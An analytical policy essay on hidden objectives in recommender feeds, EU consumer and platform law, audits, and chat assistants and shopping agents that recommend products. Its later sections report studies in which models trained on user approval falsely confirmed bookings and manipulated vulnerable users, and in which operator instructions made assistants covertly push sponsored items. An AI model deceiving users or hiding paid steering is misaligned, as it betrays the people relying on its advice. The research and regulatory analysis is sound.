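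The case was about how the apps work, not what people post on them. The companies argued that the woman's family history, learning disabilities and difficulties at home and school contributed to her problems (CBS News). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

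A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's child exploitation laws. Meta said it would appeal. That case has less bearing on ranking. Jury selection began in late October for another trial, against Meta and Snap, over features such as endless scrolling (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*).

Six million dollars is a trivial sum for these companies, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. Still, the verdict is one jury's judgment about one woman's history, so it cannot establish how many other people endless scrolling has harmed.

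A company could respond to a finding that it failed to warn users by adding a warning and keeping the feed as it is, but a warning may not excuse a negligent design. Neither finding does much for someone with a small loss. A person who sleeps forty minutes less than they would like has no claim worth a lawyer's time, even if ten million others are in the same position. Trivago's customers also mostly lost small amounts, and it took a regulator to act.

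### How far the law should go

Supporters of bans argue that companies are in a position to act because they design these features, test them and profit from them. Domínguez de Olazábal therefore objects to a law that leaves users to protect themselves. She also argues that vulnerability comes and goes with exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble, so users may have to find and use an off switch when they are least able to.

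The arguments against restricting design by law vary in strength. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that studies technology policy, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these design features cause addiction, and that a law against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could as easily apply to books and television.

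ITIF is right that the word "addictive" overstates the evidence. The feed experiments on adults found no detectable average effect on well-being, though a minority could still be badly affected. But Article 17 requires a switch and does not depend on a diagnosis. A feature can take up an hour that someone wanted for something else without making them ill. The comparison with books fails on the most important point, because a novel's next chapter does not change according to where each reader slows down. Television is a better comparison than it used to be, because streaming services now recommend and autoplay as well.

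The word "excessive" is difficult to apply because people disagree about which hours users lose and which they spend as they wish. The impact assessment estimates that the DFA's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, but such a figure depends on making that distinction.

Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission that existing law is enough, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, makes the same argument for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body. The laws do overlap, but the DSA's ban on deceptive design does not apply to practices covered by consumer law, which has had no explicit ban of its own.

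Media companies' trade groups make a narrower argument in a joint letter summarised in MLex's *EU’s digital fairness law could disproportionately hit media, trade groups say* (2026). They say that autoplay is not inherently harmful and that the law should concentrate on services that pose a real risk. This seems fair. Autoplay that moves to the next episode of a series someone has chosen differs from autoplay that moves to whatever a recommender predicts will hold them longest, and Article 17 would be better if it made that distinction.

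An outright ban makes sense for practices that hardly anyone would choose if they understood them, such as fake notifications. The same reasoning would justify extending the ban on hidden paid placement from search results to feeds. But plenty of people like autoplay and endless scrolling, so the law could instead require these features to be off by default. People who want them could turn them on with one tap, and everyone else would be better protected than if they had to find a switch to turn them off.

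A ranking objective is harder to ban, since every ranking has to maximise something and companies could evade any list of forbidden objectives by renaming theirs. Articles 34 and 35 are better suited to it because they concern a feed's effects on people. They will restrain operators only if regulators insist on measurements of those effects and refuse to accept a count of deleted videos as evidence about the videos that remain.

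## Can outsiders check what a recommender is built to do?

A law against hidden ranking purposes is of little use unless someone outside the company can detect them. Outsiders see the ranking but not the reasons for it, and companies with different objectives can produce the same ranking. Telling those objectives apart usually takes an experiment or access to company records.

### Two rules, one list

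Suppose a travel site ranks three hotels, Harbour, Garden and Station, and only Harbour pays the site for a better position. The site might rank the hotels by estimated relevance alone, or it might add a bonus of 0.20 for any hotel that pays.

| Search | Harbour (pays) | Garden | Station | First by relevance alone | First with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any room | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Harbour | Harbour (1.00) |
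| Quiet room | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Garden | Harbour (0.85) |

A search for "any room" gives the same order under both rules, because the hotel that pays is also the most relevant. No one could learn which rule the site uses by repeating that search.

The search for a quiet room can show which rule the site uses, but only to someone who knows the relevance figures. An outsider who saw Harbour on top might suspect a payment, and the site's operator could reply that guests who ask for quiet tend to like it there. A cleaner test is to change only the payment. If the site uses the bonus and Harbour stops paying, Harbour's score for a quiet room falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and it drops below Garden. If payment never counted, the score and ranking stay the same.

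Even this test can miss a small bonus. Garden leads Harbour by 0.10 on relevance, so a 0.05 bonus for paying would not change their order. Finding no effect therefore rules out only a bonus larger than 0.10. Detecting a small one requires searches in which the hotels are nearly tied on relevance.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) sorts audit measures into associational, interventional and counterfactual ones. An associational measure could show that paying hotels tend to rank high, and an interventional one could show how a hotel's rank changes when it stops paying. A customer who feels cheated is asking the counterfactual question of whether they would have seen Garden first if Harbour had not paid. Outsiders can't recreate that moment, but the site could come close by rerunning the logged search with the bonus set to zero.

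*Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (2015) models how outsiders could detect bias without seeing the payments. In its model, an objective recommender knows users' tastes fairly well and ranks the items they prefer higher, while a biased one favours a small set of items regardless of users' tastes. An outsider can therefore look for items that stay near the top for people with different tastes. This would catch a crude ranking bonus, but it could also wrongly flag a hotel that nearly everyone likes.

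### The inferential gap

If Harbour does drop when it stops paying, that proves the payment affected its position, but the site's operator may still say that it uses payments as a sign of quality, as Trivago's expert argued about bids. Franck and Peitz call this kind of problem the "inferential gap" between design levers, such as rankings and defaults, and the objectives behind them.

Their paper on foreclosure suggests bridging this gap by splitting the inquiry into four questions. An investigator first measures how visible each offer is and how visibility affects what people choose, then decides which ranking to compare with the actual one. The investigator next asks what drives the difference in treatment, and finally whether that difference causes the alleged harm. Outside tests help mostly with the first two questions. The third concerns purpose, and answering it usually requires evidence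 from inside the company.

An investigator's conclusion can depend on whether the comparison allows for hotels' responses to ranking rules. If the investigator estimates the effect of removing the travel site's bonus while keeping every hotel's price the same, travellers might seem to gain. But without paid positions, a new hotel might never get noticed and might leave the site, or Harbour might cut its price to win back the top spot. Franck and Peitz point out that allowing for such responses can turn an estimated loss to consumers into a gain, or the reverse.

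Regulators who are uncertain about a platform's objectives can still intervene, for example by banning a practice that outsiders can observe. Under the EU's ban on large platforms favouring their own products, a regulator has to show that a platform gave its products better treatment, but not why. Such bans cover only practices that lawmakers thought of in advance.

### Test accounts and donated data

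A test account is a profile that researchers operate themselves, usually with a script, so they know everything it has done. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 of them on TikTok and gave each a set of interests, shown mainly by lingering on certain videos. The newspaper concluded that viewing time was the most important signal for TikTok's recommendations. One account lingered on sad videos, and eventually 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than bots.

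The experiment showed that viewing time alone could greatly change what the feed recommended, but not why TikTok had designed it that way. A company might rely on viewing time either to please viewers or to keep them watching. The leaked "TikTok Algo 101" document, which came out later that year, answered much more of that question because it listed longer sessions as a goal.

Test results also depend on how researchers set up the accounts. Solarova and colleagues favour wider use of this method but cite research in which small choices, such as session length, changed the conclusions.

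Users can donate data by letting researchers record what a platform shows them. The Markup paid a panel of Facebook users to do this. Zuckerberg had told Congress in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, but The Markup found that its panel was still getting such recommendations that December. Facebook blamed technical problems. The donated data showed that the public statement was wrong but not whether anyone at Facebook had known that, and the deception view would require such knowledge.

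Neither method lets researchers change the ranking inside the platform. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes running experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and install their own recommenders. Such an experiment could show how a recommender with an engagement objective affects users, but not whether TikTok's recommender has that objective.

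### Published code and China's registry

Published code can prove that a ranking function exists, as Twitter's 2023 release did with the boost for paying subscribers. It is much weaker evidence that a function does not exist, especially without the weights or training data. X's later code had no explicit boost, for instance, but its model could still have learned to favour subscribers. An investigator would also have to run logged requests through the published code and check whether it reproduced the feeds users got.

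Under China's 2022 rules, a company whose recommender could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service. The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022, for services including the shopping site Taobao and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The public entries are short. Taobao's essentially stated that it recommends products based on people's browsing and search history. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported later that year that companies file much more in private, including information about training data and an assessment of the algorithm's security risks.

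A registry like this puts a company's account of its algorithm on record, so an investigator who later obtains contradictory documents can show that the company misled the state. The public cannot use the registry to test that account. Chinese rules also require recommender companies to spread "positive energy", so a feed may serve the government's purposes as well as the operator's. A two-line entry does not show users to what extent it does.

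### Independent audits under Article 37

The yearly audits that Article 37 of the DSA requires of very large platforms also cover users' control over recommenders. Solarova and colleagues compared how the first auditors checked this. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared the system's output before and after changing the settings and reported that the settings affected it, but not by how much. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two services are different. At TikTok, KPMG said it could not get enough evidence to establish that the settings had worked throughout the period, because the recommenders kept changing.

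Auditors gave TikTok a negative conclusion on this point but passed the other platforms on evidence that was apparently no better. Auditors who admit what they could not check may therefore hurt their clients more than those who don't. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, and Solarova and colleagues warn that the auditors could become dependent on them.

Still, some audits are more than a formality. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But a hidden ranking bonus is harder to catch than missing age checks, which anyone can see, particularly if the bonus ran in one country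 for two weeks and the auditor sampled a different country. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) argues that auditors' samples have to represent the whole population they are judging, and the audit reports vary a lot in how they handle sampling.

The larger difficulty is that auditors test compliance with the Digital Services Act, and Article 27 requires platforms to disclose their recommenders' parameters but not their objectives. Auditors therefore have no reason to ask what the system maximises.

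### Researcher access under Article 40

Independent researchers lost sources of data when X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle the next year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give researchers a legal right to data instead. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a very large platform directly for publicly accessible data. For data that only the company holds, they must apply to a national regulator and show, among other things, that they are free of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and need the data they request.

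Researchers have had a legal route to platforms' public data since 2023, but it has often worked badly. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. The Digital Services Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", so platforms decide which posts and details to hand over, and researchers may receive less than an ordinary user can see. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International data on posts about the German election, which was less than three weeks away. X challenged the order. That December, the European Commission fined X for three breaches, one of which concerned researcher access. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six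 months to carry it out.

In practice, researchers have been able to apply for internal data since October 2025, when the EU's application portal began operating. This route is more promising for questions about purpose, because a recital to the detailed rules mentions the results of platforms' A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different users, as something researchers might request. However, researchers have to specify the data they need, and *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that they may not know enough about a company's systems to do so. For example, a researcher who does not already suspect that a system contains a bonus for advertisers cannot easily ask for the field that records it.

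Companies can also interpret the word "data" in their own way. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that they narrow it to aggregated, predefined datasets, which would exclude a memo explaining why a team changed a weight. Article 40 covers only research into systemic risks in the EU, and a secret bonus that costs shoppers two euros each might not count as one.

### What product teams measure and reward

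The best evidence of a recommender's purpose is often a record of how the company decides which changes to launch. A trained model contains millions of numbers with no labels to explain their purpose, and engineers may replace it next month. The test that a change must pass before launch tends to last longer. If a company launches only changes that raise viewing time, its recommender will end up optimized for viewing time, even if the phrase appears nowhere in the code. Amazon's engineers reportedly did something similar with profit.

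In October 2024, faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok let Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read internal company documents quoted in the state's complaint. The documents concerned a tool that prompted teenagers to stop after a set time, 60 minutes a day by default. In TikTok's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the platform, and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok said the complaint cherry-picked quotations and took old documents out of context.

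No test account could have uncovered this. The success measure suggests that the tool had a different purpose, but an outsider who measured the drop of a minute and a half could have concluded that TikTok had tried to reduce use and failed. Isola found a related weakness in TikTok's 2025 risk report, where the company judges tools for users by how many people adopt them and not by their effect.

TikTok's complaint about context is a fair warning against relying on one employee's sentence, but a full set of launch decisions would be harder to explain away. Suppose the company behind the invented video app tested 20 changes that raised viewing time but lowered viewers' ratings, and 20 that raised ratings but lowered viewing time. If it launched 18 of the first group and one of the second, it plainly cared more about viewing time. This applies the revealed preference argument to the company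 instead of its viewers. The argument works better for the company because product managers make these decisions at work with the figures in front of them, whereas viewers may be choosing late at night when they are tired.

Large companies have their own reasons to keep such records. Chen (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, explains that even inside Netflix, raw views and clicks combine the effects of a title's quality, the model's behaviour, screen position and audience size. Netflix therefore estimates what its recommenders would have done, and how people would have responded, without a particular title or model decision. An operator with such a system could answer the question about Harbour's payment far more easily than any outsider.

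### Privacy, security and cost

Platforms object that opening their systems would compromise users' privacy. The worry is reasonable, since viewing histories can reveal illness or sexuality, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected Facebook data. But companies sometimes overstate it. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the advertisements they saw, and cited its privacy settlement with the FTC. The FTC replied that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Much of the evidence about a recommender's purpose, such as ranking weights and launch memos, also involves no personal data.

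The objection that disclosure would help spammers and rivals is weak when only a regulator or a vetted researcher sees the material. Article 40 also lets a platform ask for changes to a request if complying would endanger its security or trade secrets.

The cost of an annual audit is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones, but Articles 37 and 40 apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Researchers may find the data access process harder to afford than platforms do. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to fund their application for data.

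### What a regulator would have to prove

In an ordinary civil case in Australia or the United States, a regulator must show that its account is more likely true than not. The DSA sets no fixed threshold for audits. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and the Commission judges case by case whether it is. To prove an undisclosed intended function, a regulator would need evidence for each of its four defining conditions.

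| Condition | Evidence that would be enough | What the court had in the Trivago case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chose it | Launch decisions or team targets showing that staff knew what the function did and built or kept it for that reason | The design of the algorithm, which the judge found was not accidental |
| It shapes the ranking | Real requests run again with the function switched off | Two experts' analyses of company data |
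| Users were not told | Dated copies of labels, screens and help pages | The site's changing wording up to 2019 |
| Knowing would matter | A trial in which some users see a plain disclosure and others don't | An inference from the prices people could have paid |

The evidence in the first two rows needs to be used together, because a memo might describe a plan that the company dropped, and a replay might reveal an effect that nobody noticed. A company would find it very hard to rebut the combination of a memo proposing a ranking bonus for advertisers, a log showing that the bonus launched, and a replay in which advertisers' posts rank lower without it, even if no employee ever called the bonus secret.

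Regulators, unlike outside researchers, can often demand a company's internal documents. In January 2025, the European Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it, and to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. The preservation order matters because a company that expects an investigation may delete records or stop writing things down. Lawmakers could go further by requiring large operators to keep records of every launch decision for several years, and by allowing courts to infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the operator.

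A regulator can win without proving intent. The Trivago case did not require such proof, and neither does Article 25 of the DSA. To stop a practice, it is usually enough to show what the ranking did and what users were told. Proof of intent is needed only to show that the company deceived people in the ordinary moral sense.

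## Chat assistants and shopping agents that recommend

Someone who suspects a travel site of favouring hotels that pay it can scroll down to see which hotels came second and third. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT may answer a request for a quiet room by describing only one hotel. A shopping agent also books the room, so the customer may see little more than a receipt.

Suppose the invented travel site, where only the Harbour hotel pays for a better position, replaces its list with an assistant. When a customer asks for a quiet room, the assistant recommends Harbour as a lovely, peaceful choice and never mentions Garden, the more relevant hotel. On an ordinary results page, people can scroll past advertisements or block them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that in a chat, the same model answers the question, picks the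 products and writes their descriptions.

Conversation also has an advantage, because the customer can ask what else was available or whether Harbour pays. But the customer can't rely on the reply if the operator has told the assistant to hide the payment, or if the payment affected an earlier step that the assistant has no record of.

### Where a hidden purpose can enter

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, which a company trains first on text and then by rewarding some replies over others. An operator could reward replies that lead to bookings at Harbour. The resulting preference would be spread across billions of the model's numbers, so nobody could trace it to a single one.

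Training can also produce steering that nobody wanted. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on approval from simulated users. Some of these users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned an error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was falsely confirming the booking or questioning whether the trip was a good idea.

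In another set of simulated conversations, modelled on therapy, only 2% of the users were easily swayed. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and encouraged harmful habits in them, while treating the others normally. An auditor whose test accounts behaved like the other 98% would have found nothing wrong. The manipulation was a side effect, so it wouldn't count as an undisclosed intended function unless a company found it and kept it because it brought approval.

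Operators also give an assistant standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and users normally don't see. An operator could build in a hidden purpose by adding one sentence, such as "If several hotels fit, describe Harbour most warmly." This is probably the easiest method to use and the easiest to prove, because an investigator who obtained the instructions could read the sentence, delete it, run the same requests again and compare the answers.

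An assistant that needs current prices has to look them up. If it uses a shop's own search, it gets results in the shop's order, including paid positions, even if the assistant's operator has no deal with anyone. The operator may also rank the products itself in a way that boosts sellers that pay, or decide which of two booking services the assistant calls.

Fees give the operator a motive to steer users, but they don't change the recommendations until they affect one of these steps. Even a uniform fee can create this motive. If every hotel pays 3% of the bill, the operator earns more from expensive rooms, though it has no reason to prefer Harbour to an equally expensive rival.

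A recommendation can be slanted even without a sponsor. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, cite a study of a chat recommender that tended to suggest cheaper restaurants when a request included a name associated with Black communities, a bias that presumably nobody paid for.

### An experiment with sponsored books

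Salvi and colleagues tested how well a chat assistant can steer people and whether they notice. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with an assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

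| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
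| Chat with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference in either format. The large effect came from what the assistant wrote about them. The operator of a feed pursues a hidden purpose mainly by reordering items, but the operator of a chat assistant can do so by changing the descriptions without changing the order. A rule that deals only with paid positions could fail to cover this.

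Only 22.3% of people who met open persuasion and 14.6% of those who met concealed persuasion reported any bias. Those who noticed could usually name the books being promoted. Hiding the persuasion roughly halved the number of extra choices it won, so an operator would have to weigh sales against the risk of discovery.

### Why the labels did so little

Warning participants in advance and labeling each promoted book "Sponsored" lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a drop of about 12 points. The result is still discouraging, because most shops disclose less than this.

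After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that many of them had not taken in the labels.

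Clearer labels on search pages have cut clicks on advertisements by about a quarter. A label in a chat may have less effect because the user also reads several sentences in favor of the product. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

The study also doesn't show that steering left people with worse books. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest, and participants valued them about as much. Real sponsorship isn't assigned at random, and a seller with a poor product has more reason than most to pay for a recommendation. The stakes were also low, since a bad choice cost participants at most a dollar.

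*LLMAdBench* (2026) evaluates the design of advertisements in chatbot answers by having people compare two versions of an answer. They judge separately which advertisement reads more naturally, which is easier to notice, and which feels more trustworthy and less manipulative. Separate judgments are useful because readers may miss an advertisement that fits smoothly into an answer. An operator that tested only which version people preferred could therefore end up hiding its advertising unintentionally.

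### When the sponsored product is a bad deal

Harm to the user is easier to see when the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study of 23 leading models in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight. The flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it.

The paper repeated the tests on ten open models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment, and came close to the earlier study's central estimate. It also found that a request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) long, countered the sponsored recommendations in all twelve models.

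Asking for a table probably works because it lets users see the options and their prices side by side again, which the conversation had prevented. But users have to think of asking, and a table can't include a flight that the assistant's search never returned. An operator could also instruct the assistant not to produce tables.

Whether a model should follow such instructions depends partly on what the operator has offered users. Few customers would be shocked if an airline's own assistant recommended that airline's flights. But when a general assistant invites people to ask for advice, they have more reason to expect recommendations chosen to suit them, just as they would from a page headed "Recommended for you" rather than "Products".

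None of these experiments tested a live assistant running under its company's own instructions. They show what an operator could do, but are not evidence that any AI company secretly steers users towards sponsors.

### What the companies promise

AI companies used to be wary of advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called chat advertising "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" in remarks quoted by Salvi and colleagues. In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the advertisements would be labelled, separate from the answers and have no influence on them, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. It also said it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

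If OpenAI keeps to this, ads in ChatGPT will be more like ads on a search page than like the persuasive assistant in the book experiment, because ChatGPT's answers won't promote the advertised product.

Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, took the opposite position the following month. It promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, sponsored links and advertisers' influence on answers. Anthropic argued that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to prolong conversations. The argument has some force, since a similar incentive led feeds to maximise viewing time, but a company that relies on subscriptions also wants people to keep coming back. Anthropic did not rule out revisiting the policy, and said it would explain its reasons if it did so.

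Outsiders could partly check OpenAI's promise by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often the answers mention advertisers. The comparison would be rough if free and paid accounts used different models. OpenAI could run a much more reliable test by withholding advertisements from a random group of free users and publishing any difference between the answers they and other free users receive.

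When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each completed sale and said the fee did not influence product results. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they offered the checkout, because that made buying easier. Both statements can be true, and merchants that paid the fee could still gain an advantage from offering the checkout. An outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI used this factor for shoppers' convenience or for its own income.

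OpenAI's newer personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the company had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Someone who lets an agent like this shop unsupervised might never learn which sellers it passed over.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would require of agents

The DFA proposal has two articles on software that makes contracts for consumers. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work on AI agents informed the Commission, considers them the proposal's most innovative part. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Busch sees the duty to inform consumers as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents". Busch adds in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that neither the DSA nor the EU's AI Act regulates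 purchasing agents.

The rules cover any "automated system" that can make decisions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's, so it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, according to the law firm Bristows, quoted by Dolejš. A tool is covered even if its user approves every purchase.

Under Article 26, a consumer who first uses an agent would have to choose one of three settings:

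- The agent asks before every contract.
- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- It never asks.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. Before each request, the agent would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller.

Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent must disclose any payment its provider receives for proposing a contract, and any conflict of interest with the merchant. In either case, the agent must also get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer chose never to be asked. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to get confirmation each time. Breaking the rule would count as an unfair commercial practice in itself.

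This duty, which Legal 500 calls a duty of loyalty, is closer to a duty to disclose the payment and get the customer's agreement. An agent that did both could still propose Harbour to someone who would be better off at Garden.

Unlike ordinary disclosure, the pause gives companies a reason to give up commissions, because an agent that keeps interrupting is less useful. If most agents take commissions anyway, people may learn to approve everything, as they did with cookie banners. The book experiment gives little reason to expect a bare notice of payment to change many decisions. A better notice would also name the best option that pays no commission: "Harbour pays us a commission. Garden doesn't, and it is quieter."

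The rule may not cover payments to the sites an agent searches. If a shop sells positions in its search results and an independent agent picks from the top results, the agent's provider has received nothing and may have no conflict to disclose. The shop must still label paid results, but the customer would learn of the payment only if the agent passed the label on.

Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services, and Article 27 relaxes some information duties when software acts for both buyer and seller. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal gives consumers a high level of protection when agents are involved.

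### How the existing rules on paid ranking apply

An assistant that can recommend products but can't conclude a contract falls outside Article 26, so the EU's older ban on hidden paid positions in search results matters more. EU consumer law defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them. "Find me a quiet hotel in Lisbon" looks like a search even if the answer names only one hotel. The case for applying the ban is weaker if the assistant brings up a hotel unprompted while helping to plan a wedding. It is also unclear whether a paid-for favourable description counts as a higher position. The general ban on misleading omissions could cover both situations, but a regulator would have to show that the payment mattered to consumers' decisions.

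The DSA's rules on recommenders fit assistants less well. They apply to online platforms, which store information from users and spread it to the public, whereas an assistant writes its own answers and gives them privately.

In the United States, the general ban on deceptive practices applies to chatbots as it does to search pages. In a 2013 letter to search engines, FTC staff anticipated voice assistants and advised making disclosures aloud when results were spoken.

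### Loyalty and access

American proposals for agents go beyond requiring candour. Under the draft AI AGENT Act, as summarised by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty and face limits on making money from users' data. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* argues that the duty should bind both the company that trained the model and the one that offers the agent. This would prevent either company from blaming the other for slanted recommendations.

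Loyalty is easier to define for an agent than for a feed. To judge whether a video app served a viewer's interests, a court would have to decide how that person ought to spend an evening. A customer gives an agent a task, and Stanford HAI would limit the duty of loyalty to that task. If the customer asked for the quietest room under €150 and the agent booked Harbour when Garden was quieter and cheaper, a court could compare the booking with the request. A vague request, such as "somewhere nice", would make that comparison much easier to dispute.

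Loyal agents also need access to shops, and a shop that sells advertising has reason to keep out software that ignores ads. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud statute. Warner's draft would require large platforms to work with independent agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. If shops could block these agents, customers who want help shopping on a site might have to rely on the shop's own assistant, and the shop also earns money from the sellers its assistant recommends.
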